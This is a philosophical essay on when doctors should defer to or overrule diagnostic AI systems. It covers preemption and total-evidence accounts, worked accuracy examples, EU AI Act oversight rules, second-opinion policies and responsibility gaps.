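The results in this example depend heavily on the assumption that the doctor and the system make errors independently. Suppose they are still right 80% and 90% of the time but tend to miss the same faint abnormalities, so that both are wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 instead of 20. They then disagree in only 200 cases, and the system is right in 150 of them, or 75%. Only the doctor is right in the other 50, down from 80, so even perfect overruling would raise accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

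The overlap in errors also makes agreement less reassuring. An answer that both of them give is right about 94% of the time (750 out of 800 cases), compared with about 97% (720 out of 740) when their errors are independent.

The rule for overruling still holds in a more general form. In cases where the doctor has confidence *c*, she will be right a fraction *c* of the time if she follows her own judgment. If she follows the system, she will be right as often as it is on those same cases. So she should compare her confidence with the system's accuracy on the cases where she feels this sure. The system's overall accuracy of 90% may mislead her. If both find the same scans easy, the system might be right 97% of the time on the scans about which she is 95% sure, and she should then defer to it despite her confidence.

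At the far end, the doctor's reading adds nothing to the system's output. She would agree with the system 87.5% of the time whether or not it was right, which would still make her right in 80% of cases. They would disagree in 125 cases out of 1,000, and the system would be right in 90% of those, exactly as often as it is right overall. If she were well calibrated, her confidence could never exceed 90%, because the output would already reflect everything she had to go on. Preemption is the correct policy for this doctor, so its defenders need to show that doctors using a good system are usually like her.

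According to *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a clinician's errors are largely idiosyncratic, while a model's errors are systematic and affect whole groups of patients at every institution that runs it. If so, doctors who disagree with a model will sometimes be right about the patients it gets wrong.

### The total evidence view

According to the *total evidence view*, the system's output is a weighty reason that the user should combine with her other reasons. Christoph Jäger, Katherine Dormandy and Jennifer Lackey have defended views of this kind about human experts. Lange cites a formal model of deference by Sofia Bokros in support. Bokros's model belongs to "accuracy-first" epistemology, which assesses degrees of belief by how close they are to the truth.

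Jäger's main objection to preemption concerns cases in which the expert and the other person already agree. Suppose the doctor had read the scan as abnormal before the system flagged it. On the preemption thesis, she should now discard her own reasons and rely only on the flag. In the example with independent errors, this would leave her 90% sure of something that is true in 97% of such cases. Jäger calls the preemptive approach "Hobbesian" and prefers a "Socratic" one, in which an authority also helps people judge how much their own reasons are worth and so understand the subject better.

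Weighing also gives a different result from preemption when the doctor and the system disagree. In the same example, the doctor starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the scan is normal, and the system's flag favors an abnormality by 9 to 1. The combined odds of an abnormality are 9 to 4, or 69%, which matches how often the system is right when they disagree. A preemptionist would be 90% sure. Both would say "abnormal", but if a biopsy were worth its risks only when the probability was at least 80%, the preemptionist would order one and the doctor who weighed the evidence would look for more evidence first. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue more formally that a version of preemption developed by Grundmann and others is false, given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

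A preemptionist can fairly reply that the example is biased against her view. It assumes that the doctor's errors and the system's are independent, which guarantees that the doctor's reading contains information the output lacks.

The total evidence view also doesn't specify how to weigh the evidence. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that adds the clinician's probabilities for each diagnosis to the algorithm's and rescales the totals. With the doctor at 20% for an abnormality and the system at 90%, the result is 55%, not 69%. This compromise treats the two as equals. The 69% figure is correct only if their errors are independent, and with the overlapping errors described earlier it would be 75%. A busy doctor can't be expected to work this out in her head, but she can at least follow preemption easily.

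Lange's version of the view is meant to be easier to apply. A user deciding whether something is true should withhold or reconsider deference to the system if any of four conditions holds.

1. **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, as when a hospital uses software tested on adults to read a child's scan.
2. **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
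3. **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the patient's lung surgery last month.

Otherwise, the user defers. Lange thinks the rule keeps experts engaged, because they have to watch for these conditions, and supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone. He adds that few current AI systems will easily meet the standards for deference. Narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results.

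### Can preemption answer its critics?

Lange presents three objections to preemption and argues that each is more serious for AI. Defenders of preemption have replies to all three, but they wrote most of them with human experts in mind.

**Missed reasons.** An expert who is far better than a layperson in general can still lack something the layperson knows. Lange adds that a system's good record and its opacity may together lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, points out that medical statistics describe groups and an individual patient may be an outlier, so applying the statistics to that patient takes interpretation and background knowledge. Pozzi and colleagues likewise note that a patient's experience of illness may sometimes not fit the diagnostic categories available to a system.

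Grundmann replies that preemption never covered such cases. On his version, an expert's judgment preempts a layperson's reasons only if the layperson has no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer. The doctor who knows about the surgery can therefore still use that evidence.

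He also argues for setting aside shared evidence. With Jan Constantin, he developed a version of preemption based on *source-sensitive defeat*, in which a defeater targets the credibility of a particular source, here the layperson's own assessment of the evidence. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, reconstructs the argument as follows. If a layperson gives her own evidence any weight, her confidence will differ at least slightly from the expert's. But she has good reason to think that the expert has the same evidence and is better at assessing it. It would therefore be irrational for her to choose a different level of confidence when she has reason to think it is less accurate than the expert's, which she could simply adopt.

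Lackey suggests that a layperson could do better by following the expert except when she is sure the expert is wrong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, replies that laypeople are often sure of false things, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. This is a good reply about laypeople, but the 90% rule suggests it can't be right in general. Lackey's policy works for anyone whose certainty is a good enough guide to the truth, and whether a doctor's certainty is good enough has to be measured.

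The argument is also harder to apply to a doctor using AI than to a patient listening to a doctor. Hexsel restricts it to laypeople, people with sparse information about a field, and a radiologist is not a layperson about scans. A human specialist has usually seen the patient's notes, and a doctor can ask her whether she has, whereas software has only the inputs that somebody connected to it. This helps the preemptionist in one way, because a doctor who knows that a system receives only images can tell exactly what information it lacked. It is much harder to tell how a chatbot has used a 200-page patient record.

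If people have learned to trust a bad authority, preemption seems to entrench that trust by taking away the reasons they would need to recognize that the authority is bad. Lackey makes the related objection that preemption leaves them unable to reject even absurd claims. Zagzebski gives the example of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Lange thinks AI makes entrenchment worse because algorithms can shape what users see, often invisibly, and give no sign of hesitation or self-doubt.

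Zagzebski answers that a person can always withdraw the judgment that somebody is an authority. Grundmann doesn't think she is entitled to say this. If the expert's word has reduced a patient's medical reasons to nothing, the patient can't then use them to dismiss the expert. He needs reasons from outside the field, such as that nobody could swallow that many pills. Grundmann accepts that some absurd-sounding claims will therefore get through, and thinks this is often good. For example, if somebody lengthens a rope around the earth's equator by 12 metres, it will hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, which most people find impossible to believe until they do the calculation.

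Hexsel has a similar answer to a harder case of Lackey's, in which a doctor assaults a patient and assures her that it is a standard procedure. The patient needs no medical knowledge to reason that he would say so whether or not it was true. The same reasoning works for an AI system if the user knows enough about who runs it. If a doctor knows that a vendor has set its software to flag nearly everything in order to sell follow-up tests, she can infer that it would have flagged the scan either way, so the flag is very weak evidence. Without that knowledge she can't make the inference, which is roughly Lange's worry.

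Grundmann's answer is less convincing when a doctor uses software that makes gross errors. Suppose a dosing system recommends a hundred times the usual dose because of a mistake with units. The doctor rejects the recommendation because of what she knows about the drug, and that knowledge is within the field. Grundmann denies that she can treat an output's absurdity as a sign of malfunction, since that would be like Fred using the vividness of the red to argue that the lamp must be off. But suppose the hospital has reviewed past cases and found that the software is nearly always wrong when it recommends a dose that pharmacists consider absurd. The track record then shows that absurdity is a sign of malfunction. The track-record argument supports whichever policy has the best record, and here that policy includes overruling the software when its output is absurd.

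One objection to preemption is that the doctor gives up her own reasons and, if the system is opaque, gets only its output in return. Jäger and Dormandy raise a version of this objection about human experts, though human experts can usually explain themselves. Lange says that a doctor who defers in this way to an opaque system has cut herself off from her own medical reasoning.

Grundmann replies that preemption limits only what a person may rationally use in forming a particular belief. On this view the doctor keeps her own reasons, and she can still study the shadow on the scan, teach a student from it, and remember why it looked harmless to her. This answers the objection as a point of logic, but a doctor who never gets to use her own reading may stop reading scans carefully, so the loss of skill that Lange worries about could still follow.

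*Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) objects to preemption itself, describing it as a kind of closed-mindedness towards oneself. It also argues that epistemic authority differs too much from political authority for Raz's argument to carry over. This second argument has some merit. The parties to an arbitration need the dispute to end, which gives them a reason to drop their own arguments even if the arbitrator is no wiser than they are. A doctor may need to decide by noon, but the deadline doesn't justify more confidence in the diagnosis than her evidence supports.

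### Is Lange's rule really different?

Someone who rejects preemption still has to explain what is wrong with ignoring a good expert. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what positive duties people might have towards their epistemic superiors if the preemption thesis is false. Lange answers that people should defer by default, which brings him surprisingly close to the view he rejects.

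Nearly all of his four conditions have counterparts in preemption with defeaters. Grundmann limits an expert's authority to a domain and exempts evidence that the expert lacks. Independent evidence of bias or recurring errors would undermine the judgment that the source is an expert. If two equally good authorities contradict each other, a preemptionist can't replace her reasons with both judgments, so she presumably has to suspend belief or find out more. Grundmann allows more room for dissent than Lange in one respect, because he makes an exception where the same evidence permits several rational answers, which probably covers many treatment decisions.

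A case in which a well-calibrated doctor disagrees with the system about a scan shows how close the two views are. She is 95% sure that the scan is normal. When she is that sure, she is right 95% of the time, while the system is right 90% of the time on the same scans. She has only the image that the system has, the system is working within its validated domain, nobody has found a bias in it, and no other authority has looked at the scan. None of Lange's conditions clearly applies, so on his rule she should defer. If she simply weighed the evidence, she would overrule the system and be right more often. Lange's rule gives the preemptionist's answer here, which doesn't fit well with his own definition of the total evidence view, on which the output is one reason among others.

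He could say that the doctor is a "comparably reliable" authority, so her disagreement triggers the third condition. But then an experienced specialist would hardly ever have to defer. He could also say that her training has let her notice something the system plausibly failed to consider, and that this is novel evidence. But with an opaque system, it is nearly always plausible that something was left out. Users will therefore weigh the evidence almost every time if "plausibly" is read generously, and defer almost every time if it is read strictly.

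A preemptionist could also accommodate this doctor by saying that she may not count the look of the shadow but may count the fact that she is 95% sure, as she would count a reading from an instrument with a known error rate. That seems reasonable, but it gives up most of what made preemption distinctive, because the doctor's own judgment again counts as evidence, with a weight that depends on her record.

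The two views still differ in practice when one of the conditions applies. If the doctor remembers the lung surgery, a preemptionist would have her combine that fact with the flag but still ignore her own impression of the scan. Lange would let her use her own reasoning again, or give the system the new information and ask again. The preemptionist's restriction will prevent some mistakes if her impressions of scans like this one are poor, but it will make her miss some correct diagnoses if they are good.

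## Who should settle a disagreement

A doctor who has worked out how far a system's flag should change her mind may still have to decide what to do. Suppose she thinks a scan is probably normal, but the system has flagged it, and someone must order a biopsy or send the patient home by this afternoon. Professional guidelines and EU law generally leave that choice to her. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, would have her ask another physician. Pozzi and colleagues think she should first find out what kind of disagreement she has with the system.

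### The human final say

Pozzi and colleagues collect several guidelines that give a person the last word, an idea philosophers also discuss as "meaningful human control". Under the Montreal Declaration of 2018, a person should make any final decision that affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit. The American Medical Association recommended in 2024 that, with few exceptions, someone involved in a medical decision should be able to override the model. The World Health Organization recommends the same power for clinicians in its guidance.

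One reason to give the doctor the last word is that treatment decisions involve values as well as probabilities. But this is at least as good a reason to give it to the patient, because the doctor has no special insight into what somebody else fears most. It supports choosing the doctor mainly because she can ask the patient about those fears.

The doctor may also have information that the system lacks. Sarah Collins Rossetti, who studies nursing informatics, makes a similar point about nurses in an abstract for a February 2026 conference at Columbia University's Data Science Institute. Health records don't fully capture many nursing decisions, so a model that ignores what nurses base their decisions on may fit their practice badly. The strength of this argument depends on the extra information, so it doesn't apply to a radiologist who has only the image that the system also has.

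Of the reasons for letting a person decide, accountability depends least on who knows more. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) argue in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* that when two people disagree and one of them goes ahead, others can hold that person responsible for the result. A diagnostic system can't bear responsibility and loses nothing by being wrong, so they conclude that the physician must decide, which they call her "prerogative to be wrong". This prerogative rests on her moral responsibility, not her expertise, so she would keep it even if the system outperformed her.

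The doctor may overrule the system only if she has considered its diagnosis and has adequate reasons for rejecting it. The diagnosis is evidence, and she should treat it as she would a colleague's opinion. Her willingness to take the blame is not enough, because it would do little for a patient whose tumour she missed.

This seems right about who must decide, but it doesn't show that the doctor should decide each case separately. She can answer for following the system just as she can for overruling it. A hospital could adopt a policy of always following a well-tested system on one kind of scan, as long as someone with the authority to adopt it could defend it to patients. A person would still be accountable for the decision, but would make it once for thousands of scans.

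Giving someone the final say also leaves open when they should use it. Pozzi and colleagues complain that guidelines tell users to overrule a system "when necessary" without explaining when that is, so a doctor might reject a reliable system just because she dislikes algorithms. In the earlier example, a doctor with this power could be right anywhere from 80% to 98% of the time, depending on when she used it. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, in which a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They acknowledge that this was not a medical case, and that there is little research on patients harmed when someone overrules a correct system.

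Doctors may also feel pressure to defer to an AI tool. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. She is formally free to override it, but then she has to document the decision, reassure the patient, justify forgoing a biopsy, and worry that the patient may suffer if the tool turns out to be right. They argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a reliable failsafe.

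### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers, usually the developers, to design the systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it. She must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

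Article 14 also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. The provider must supply the system in a way that helps overseers remain aware of this tendency. This requirement is fairly modest, since people can know about a bias and still have it. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 14 does not specify when overseers should override the system. A hospital whose doctors overrule a good system almost at random could therefore have the same oversight arrangements on paper as one whose doctors overrule it well.

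The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in security footage to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Suppose two checkers must both confirm a match, and each independently confirms 10% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. Together they would confirm only 1% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. That may be a good trade-off when a false match could put an innocent person in a police cell. It would be a bad one for tumours, because the hospital would send home nearly a fifth of the patients whose cancer the system had found.

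Providers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification and credit scoring. The 2028 date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which would normally include diagnostic software sold as a medical device.

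### Asking another physician

Under Kempt and Nagel's *rule of disagreement*, a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the system's must get a second physician's opinion. If the system agrees with her, she can go ahead. They compare this to breast cancer screening in Germany, where a second expert automatically checks the first one's diagnosis and problems arise only if the two differ.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, identify three premises behind the rule.

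1. If a second opinion contradicts the physician in charge, she has to justify her final diagnosis against it. If it agrees with her, she has no such extra burden.
2. Two physicians can meet this burden by exchanging reasons, which lets them find out why they disagree.
3. A physician can't exchange reasons with an AI system, because it is opaque.

Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician in charge needs another human being to talk to, even if software can help explain an AI system's output. LIME, for example, summarises which features mattered most to an output. The physician has to interpret that summary using her own assumptions, so they argue that it may be useful evidence but is not an independent check on her. If she could adjust the system's settings until its answer looked sensible, she would only be confirming what she already thought.

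Kempt and Nagel also offer an analogy in which a physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion on a scan, and the colleague disagrees but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. They think the physician must not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But the case seems to show only that the physician must now answer for the diagnosis herself. If she looks at the scan again and decides her colleague was probably right, it is hard to see why she should treat the patient for something else.

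The second premise may also be too generous to physicians. A second reader can write "suspicious" on a form and move on to the next scan without speaking to the first. If that reading is still useful, it is because the second reader is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first, which might also be true of an AI system. Kempt and Nagel could fairly reply that the first physician can still phone the second and ask why, but this option helps her explain her decision to the patient only if she uses it.

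Clinicians disagree about what sort of colleague an AI system resembles. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma detection, found that some compared the system's second opinion to that of someone more expert, and others to that of a peer or a "less expert colleague". Under the rule of disagreement, a physician who disagrees with an AI system seeks another person's opinion, whether the system is excellent or mediocre.

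### How much does a second physician help?

In the earlier example, the doctor and the system disagree in 260 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 180 of those. Suppose a second physician reads the disputed cases and her answer settles them. Like the first doctor, she is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the first doctor's and the system's. She will be right in 208 of the 260. Adding the 720 cases that the first doctor and the system both got right gives 928, or 92.8%, compared with 90% for always deferring to the system.

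To do better than deferring, she has to be right in more than 180 of the 260 disputed cases, or about 69%. This could be hard even for a physician who is right 80% of the time overall, because disputed scans are probably more difficult than average.

She may also share the first doctor's blind spots, especially if they trained together. Suppose she is right in 85% of the cases he gets right but only 60% of those he gets wrong. She is still right 80% of the time overall. In the disputed cases, however, she is right in 68 of the 80 where he is right and 108 of the 180 where the system is right. Her total of 176 is slightly worse than the 180 from always deferring to the system.

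| How the hospital settles disagreements | Right answers out of 1,000 | Second physician's readings |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the system | 900 | 0 |
| An independent second physician decides and is right in 80% of disputes | 928 | 260 |
| The second physician shares some of the first one's errors | 896 | 260 |
| The second physician is right in only 65% of disputes | 889 | 260 |
| As in the second row, but the first doctor copies the system in half of all cases | 914 | 130 |

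In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short article about the rule, Kempt and Nagel anticipate the problem in the last row. They accept that physicians may let the system go first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has given her diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. The software is probably the safer choice. In the example, copying halves the gain over deferring, from 28 correct answers to 14. It also makes much of the agreement worthless as confirmation, although nobody could tell this from the records.

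The rule does compare well with an all-human alternative. If a second physician read every scan and a third settled their disputes, with all three independent and right 80% of the time, accuracy would be 89.6%, and the hospital would need 1,320 extra readings for every 1,000 scans instead of the rule's 260. The rule is less attractive where doctors are scarce, since it requires two whenever the system disagrees. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places with no doctor, if developers can build diagnostic tools that laypeople can use. They think the need for care would then outweigh the worry about responsibility.

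Even two doctors who agree that the system is wrong should be careful. In the example with independent errors, two doctors agree that the system is wrong in 100 cases, and the system is right in 36 of them.

### Does agreement need checking too?

Jongsma and Sand reject the first premise. A physician who asks for a second opinion already has to justify asking for it and choosing that particular colleague, whatever the colleague says. Two people can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, so she can't treat a matching answer as support until she knows the reasons for it. She can't learn an opaque system's reasons, whether it agrees with her or not. They argue that if another physician is needed when the system disagrees, one is also needed when it agrees. Every case would then need another physician, and AI would no longer save the time it was supposed to save.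 They take this as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

Agreement does not guarantee that an answer is right. Pozzi and colleagues discuss "false confirmation", in which a clinician and a system make the same mistake and the clinician becomes more confident in it. In the example, the doctor and the system agree in 740 cases and are both wrong in 20 of them, or 2.7%.

But checking every agreed case would be a poor use of a second physician's time. If she is independent of both the first doctor and the system and is right 80% of the time, she will object to 16 of the 20 errors, but also to 144 of the 720 correct answers. Someone will then have to sort through 160 objections, nine out of ten of them mistaken. So a physician can owe patients a justification whether she and the system agree or disagree, without owing them the same check in both cases. A hospital could review a sample of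 agreed cases, and a larger sample if the doctor and the system tend to make the same errors. Jongsma and Sand suggest something similar when they propose giving physicians continuing duties to watch for a decline in a system's accuracy and for poor input data.

### What kind of disagreement is it?

Kempt and his co-authors had already tried to distinguish the kinds of conflict between doctors and systems. They describe three patients being checked for breast cancer. For the first, the physician writes down the wrong treatment history and the system has the right one, so the conflict comes from her *mistake*. For the second, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient who feels well, which is a *malfunction*. For the third, the physician sees no cancer and the system reports an early stage, but she can understand how it might have reached that result. Only this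 case is a *meaningful disagreement*. In the other two, whoever finds the error can adopt the answer that doesn't depend on it.

A doctor who can't make sense of a system's output often doesn't know whether the system has malfunctioned or detected something she can't. Kempt and his co-authors treat merely perceived disagreements as mistakes or malfunctions. They do allow for methods such as radiomics, which measures image features that people can't assess by eye, if the doctor deliberately asked for that analysis. But a system that outperforms doctors may do so by using patterns they can't follow, and doctors who counted its unfamiliar outputs as malfunctions would lose much of the benefit of having it.

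Pozzi and colleagues look instead at what the doctor and the system disagree about. In their hypothetical case, written with help from clinical experts, a 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the lung's minor arteries.

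A stable patient has a small acute pulmonary embolism. Untreated, the condition can kill as many as 30% of patients, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and clots this small may not need treatment. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave room for judgment. PE-TER, an imaginary system that performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about taking them again.

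Pozzi and colleagues think that deferring to PE-TER would give too much weight to its performance. They argue that researchers often inflate claims that AI outperforms doctors, and that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment advice than for diagnosis. They also object to Bjerring and Busch's suggestion that a doctor's practical knowledge might excuse her for departing from a superior system's recommendation, because this makes her experience an inferior source of evidence from the start. Overruling PE-TER would discard whatever is useful in its output. Asking another physician would take time, and that physician might recommend yet another treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug.

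More generally, they object to treating the conflict as a contest of epistemic authority. They use Keren's preemptive definition of authority and argue that clinicians usually need to put a system's output in context. This is a good objection to preemption, but not to every kind of epistemic authority. On Jäger's definition, Dr. Parker could regard PE-TER as an authority on what happened to similar patients and still combine its advice with what this patient has told her.

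They distinguish disagreements about evidence, about its weight and about values, and the same case can involve all of them.

- **Evidence.** PE-TER may rely mainly on the scan, while Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and can listen to the patient's worries. Here it makes sense to find out what each of them lacked.
- **Weight.** Both may know about the earlier bleed but differ over how much it should count. Pozzi and colleagues think such differences are unavoidable if there is no objective standard for acceptable risk.
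- **Values.** Both recommendations are cautious, since full treatment guards against the clot and monitoring guards against a bleed. Which danger matters more is partly for the patient to say.

They suggest that Dr. Parker might give a short course of blood thinners, which would partly follow PE-TER's advice. This may be a sensible treatment, but being a compromise doesn't make it one. Suppose, using invented figures, that out of 100 such patients, the clot would seriously harm 5 and 1 would have a serious bleed if they were only monitored. With a short course, those numbers would be 3 and 5, and with a full dose, 1 and 6. If no patient suffers both harms, 6 would be harmed with Dr. Parker's monitoring, 7 with PE-TER's full dose and 8 with the compromise.

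### When time is short

Pozzi and colleagues reject a second opinion here partly because an embolism needs prompt treatment. But many of their own suggestions also take time, including repeating a test, gathering more evidence and referring the patient to a different specialist. They also argue that people don't always have to resolve a disagreement. Dr. Parker can indeed go on thinking that PE-TER may be right, but someone still has to decide whether to give the patient the drug tonight, and choosing "close monitoring" instead would settle that decision in her favor.

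Their distinctions can still help her if she turns them into quick questions. She could first check whether PE-TER considered the bleeding history. It is supposed to adjust for bleeding risk, but Pozzi and colleagues also say it compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, which doesn't fit someone with kidney disease and a previous bleed. If its recommendation is based on those patients, this is the kind of domain mismatch Lange describes, and she has a good reason not to defer. If PE-TER did consider the bleed, she can explain both risks to the patient and ask which matters more. Neither step should take more than a few minutes.

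How well this works depends on what the system shows her. She can't tell from the words "full dose" whether PE-TER estimated a lower risk of bleeding than she did or gave the same risk less weight. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the more types of evidence a system uses, the harder it is for her to see how much each one counted. It would help if the screen showed the estimated risks of the clot and of bleeding separately from the recommendation, so that she could see whether the system's estimates differed from hers.

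Sometimes she will ask these questions and still not know what to do. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements is undesirable, and they are probably right that no single rule would suit every case. But emergency doctors need some default, and their department can choose one for each common situation before the patient arrives. For a stable patient with a small clot, the department might choose monitoring, decide in advance which signs would trigger treatment, and have a second physician available by phone. It would need a different default for a patient whose blood pressure is falling, because there may be no time to correct a decision to wait.

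## Who is answerable when the decision was wrong

Whatever rule a hospital adopts for disagreements between its doctors and its diagnostic system, some of the resulting decisions will harm patients. Suppose a doctor sees a faint shadow on a chest scan and thinks it may be a tumour, but the system classifies the scan as normal. The hospital has tested the system thoroughly on patients like this one. The doctor knows of nothing relevant that the system lacked, and she isn't very sure of her reading, so she follows the system and sends the patient home. Eight months later he comes back with cancer that has spread.

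On the usual view, a person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and knew enough to foresee it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled vial lacks knowledge. Neither excuse works if the person's own carelessness caused the problem, as when the driver has skipped every inspection. The doctor had control, because she could have ordered a biopsy, but she had no good reason to think the system was wrong about this scan.

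### The argument for a responsibility gap

These conditions cause little trouble with ordinary products. As Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has a sort of unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

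Matthias argues that machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because programmers no longer write the rules the machines follow, and nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has learned. A system that keeps learning in use also has to try things out, so it will make errors even when it works as its designers intended. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular delay.

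A *responsibility gap* occurs when someone seems to deserve an answer for a harm, but no person meets the usual conditions for blame. The argument that AI creates such gaps, and that they matter, goes roughly as follows.

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Learning, opaque systems cause some harms that nobody could have foreseen and prevented.
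3. The system itself can't be to blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for those harms.
5. It is bad that nobody is to blame for them.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for wrongful deaths, and that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

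In the scan case, the developers could not have known that their system would miss this shadow. The hospital's managers chose a system with an excellent record, and the doctor could not find out why it classified the scan as normal. Matthias's point about learning in use may not apply here, because many diagnostic systems stop learning before a hospital installs them, but the system is still opaque.

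The second premise is weaker than it looks. In the earlier example, a doctor who always deferred to the system would be wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, and in 80 of those her own answer would have been right. The hospital could predict roughly how many such patients there would be, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they are no guarantee against errors. Yet people are often to blame for harms that they could foresee only in this way. A drunk driver, for example, is to blame for hitting someone even though he couldn't have known whom he would hit. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) describes a common reply to Matthias along these lines, that whoever deploys a system they know to be unpredictable is responsible for what it does.

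However, the drunk driver is to blame because he took a risk for no good reason. A hospital had an excellent reason if it chose the system because the system would miss fewer tumours than its doctors. Its managers should be able to explain their choice, but they don't seem to deserve blame for it. So it is possible that nobody is to blame, even if everyone knew about the risk.

### Four kinds of gap

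A patient who accepts that nobody was to blame may still want an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call the absence of anyone to blame a *culpability gap*, which they note is older than AI, since harm in a large organisation can result from many people's small contributions. They also describe a *moral accountability gap*, a failure of answerability in which people can't explain their own conduct to one another. Their example is a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because an opaque system helped to produce it. The doctor in the scan case can say why she trusted the system, but not why it classified the scan as normal.

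A *public accountability gap* opens when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. AI can move discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private companies that are hard to question. Some US states hired contractors to build systems for allocating welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. A public hospital would face the same problem if the vendor of its scan-reading AI kept secret how it decided when a shadow counts as suspicious.

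The *active responsibility gap* arises before anything goes wrong, when designers, managers or users do not see preventing harm as part of their job, or lack the training or motivation to do it. For example, an engineer who cares only about average accuracy may never check whether the system misses faint tumours.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay the patient without explaining anything to him, and software that explained the output months later would not have helped anyone prevent the harm. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

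### Denying the gap, or denying that it matters

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If the harm can be traced to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand that someone take the blame.

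He also thinks that responsibility involves more than the knowledge and control in premise 1. People already have ways of dealing with unpredictable creatures that can't answer for themselves, such as dogs that bite, and they can likewise demand that an AI system do better in future. The patient could insist that the hospital investigate the missed tumour and have the developer correct the fault. This is a persuasive answer to someone who wants to know who is to blame, but less so to someone who wants an explanation. The patient can reasonably ask why the system missed his tumour even if nobody was at fault, and he may never find out.

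Peter Königs accepts that gaps may arise but thinks that "we need not be too concerned about them" (quoted in Champagne 2025, *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*), so he rejects premise 5. He argues that a gap can arise only when nobody has been careless or malicious. If the developer skipped its tests, or the hospital ignored reports of missed tumours, the people who did so would be to blame, however autonomous the system was. Developers and hospitals would therefore still have a reason to be careful.

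Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. This doesn't settle much, since Königs could call the gap an "absence of blame" and ask again what is wrong with it. When lightning strikes, nobody thinks the lack of anyone to blame is a further misfortune. Champagne also argues that the makers of a truly autonomous robot could not be careless about its decisions, because those decisions would have no causal link to anything they did. But he says nobody has built such a robot yet, and a system that classifies chest scans is certainly not one.

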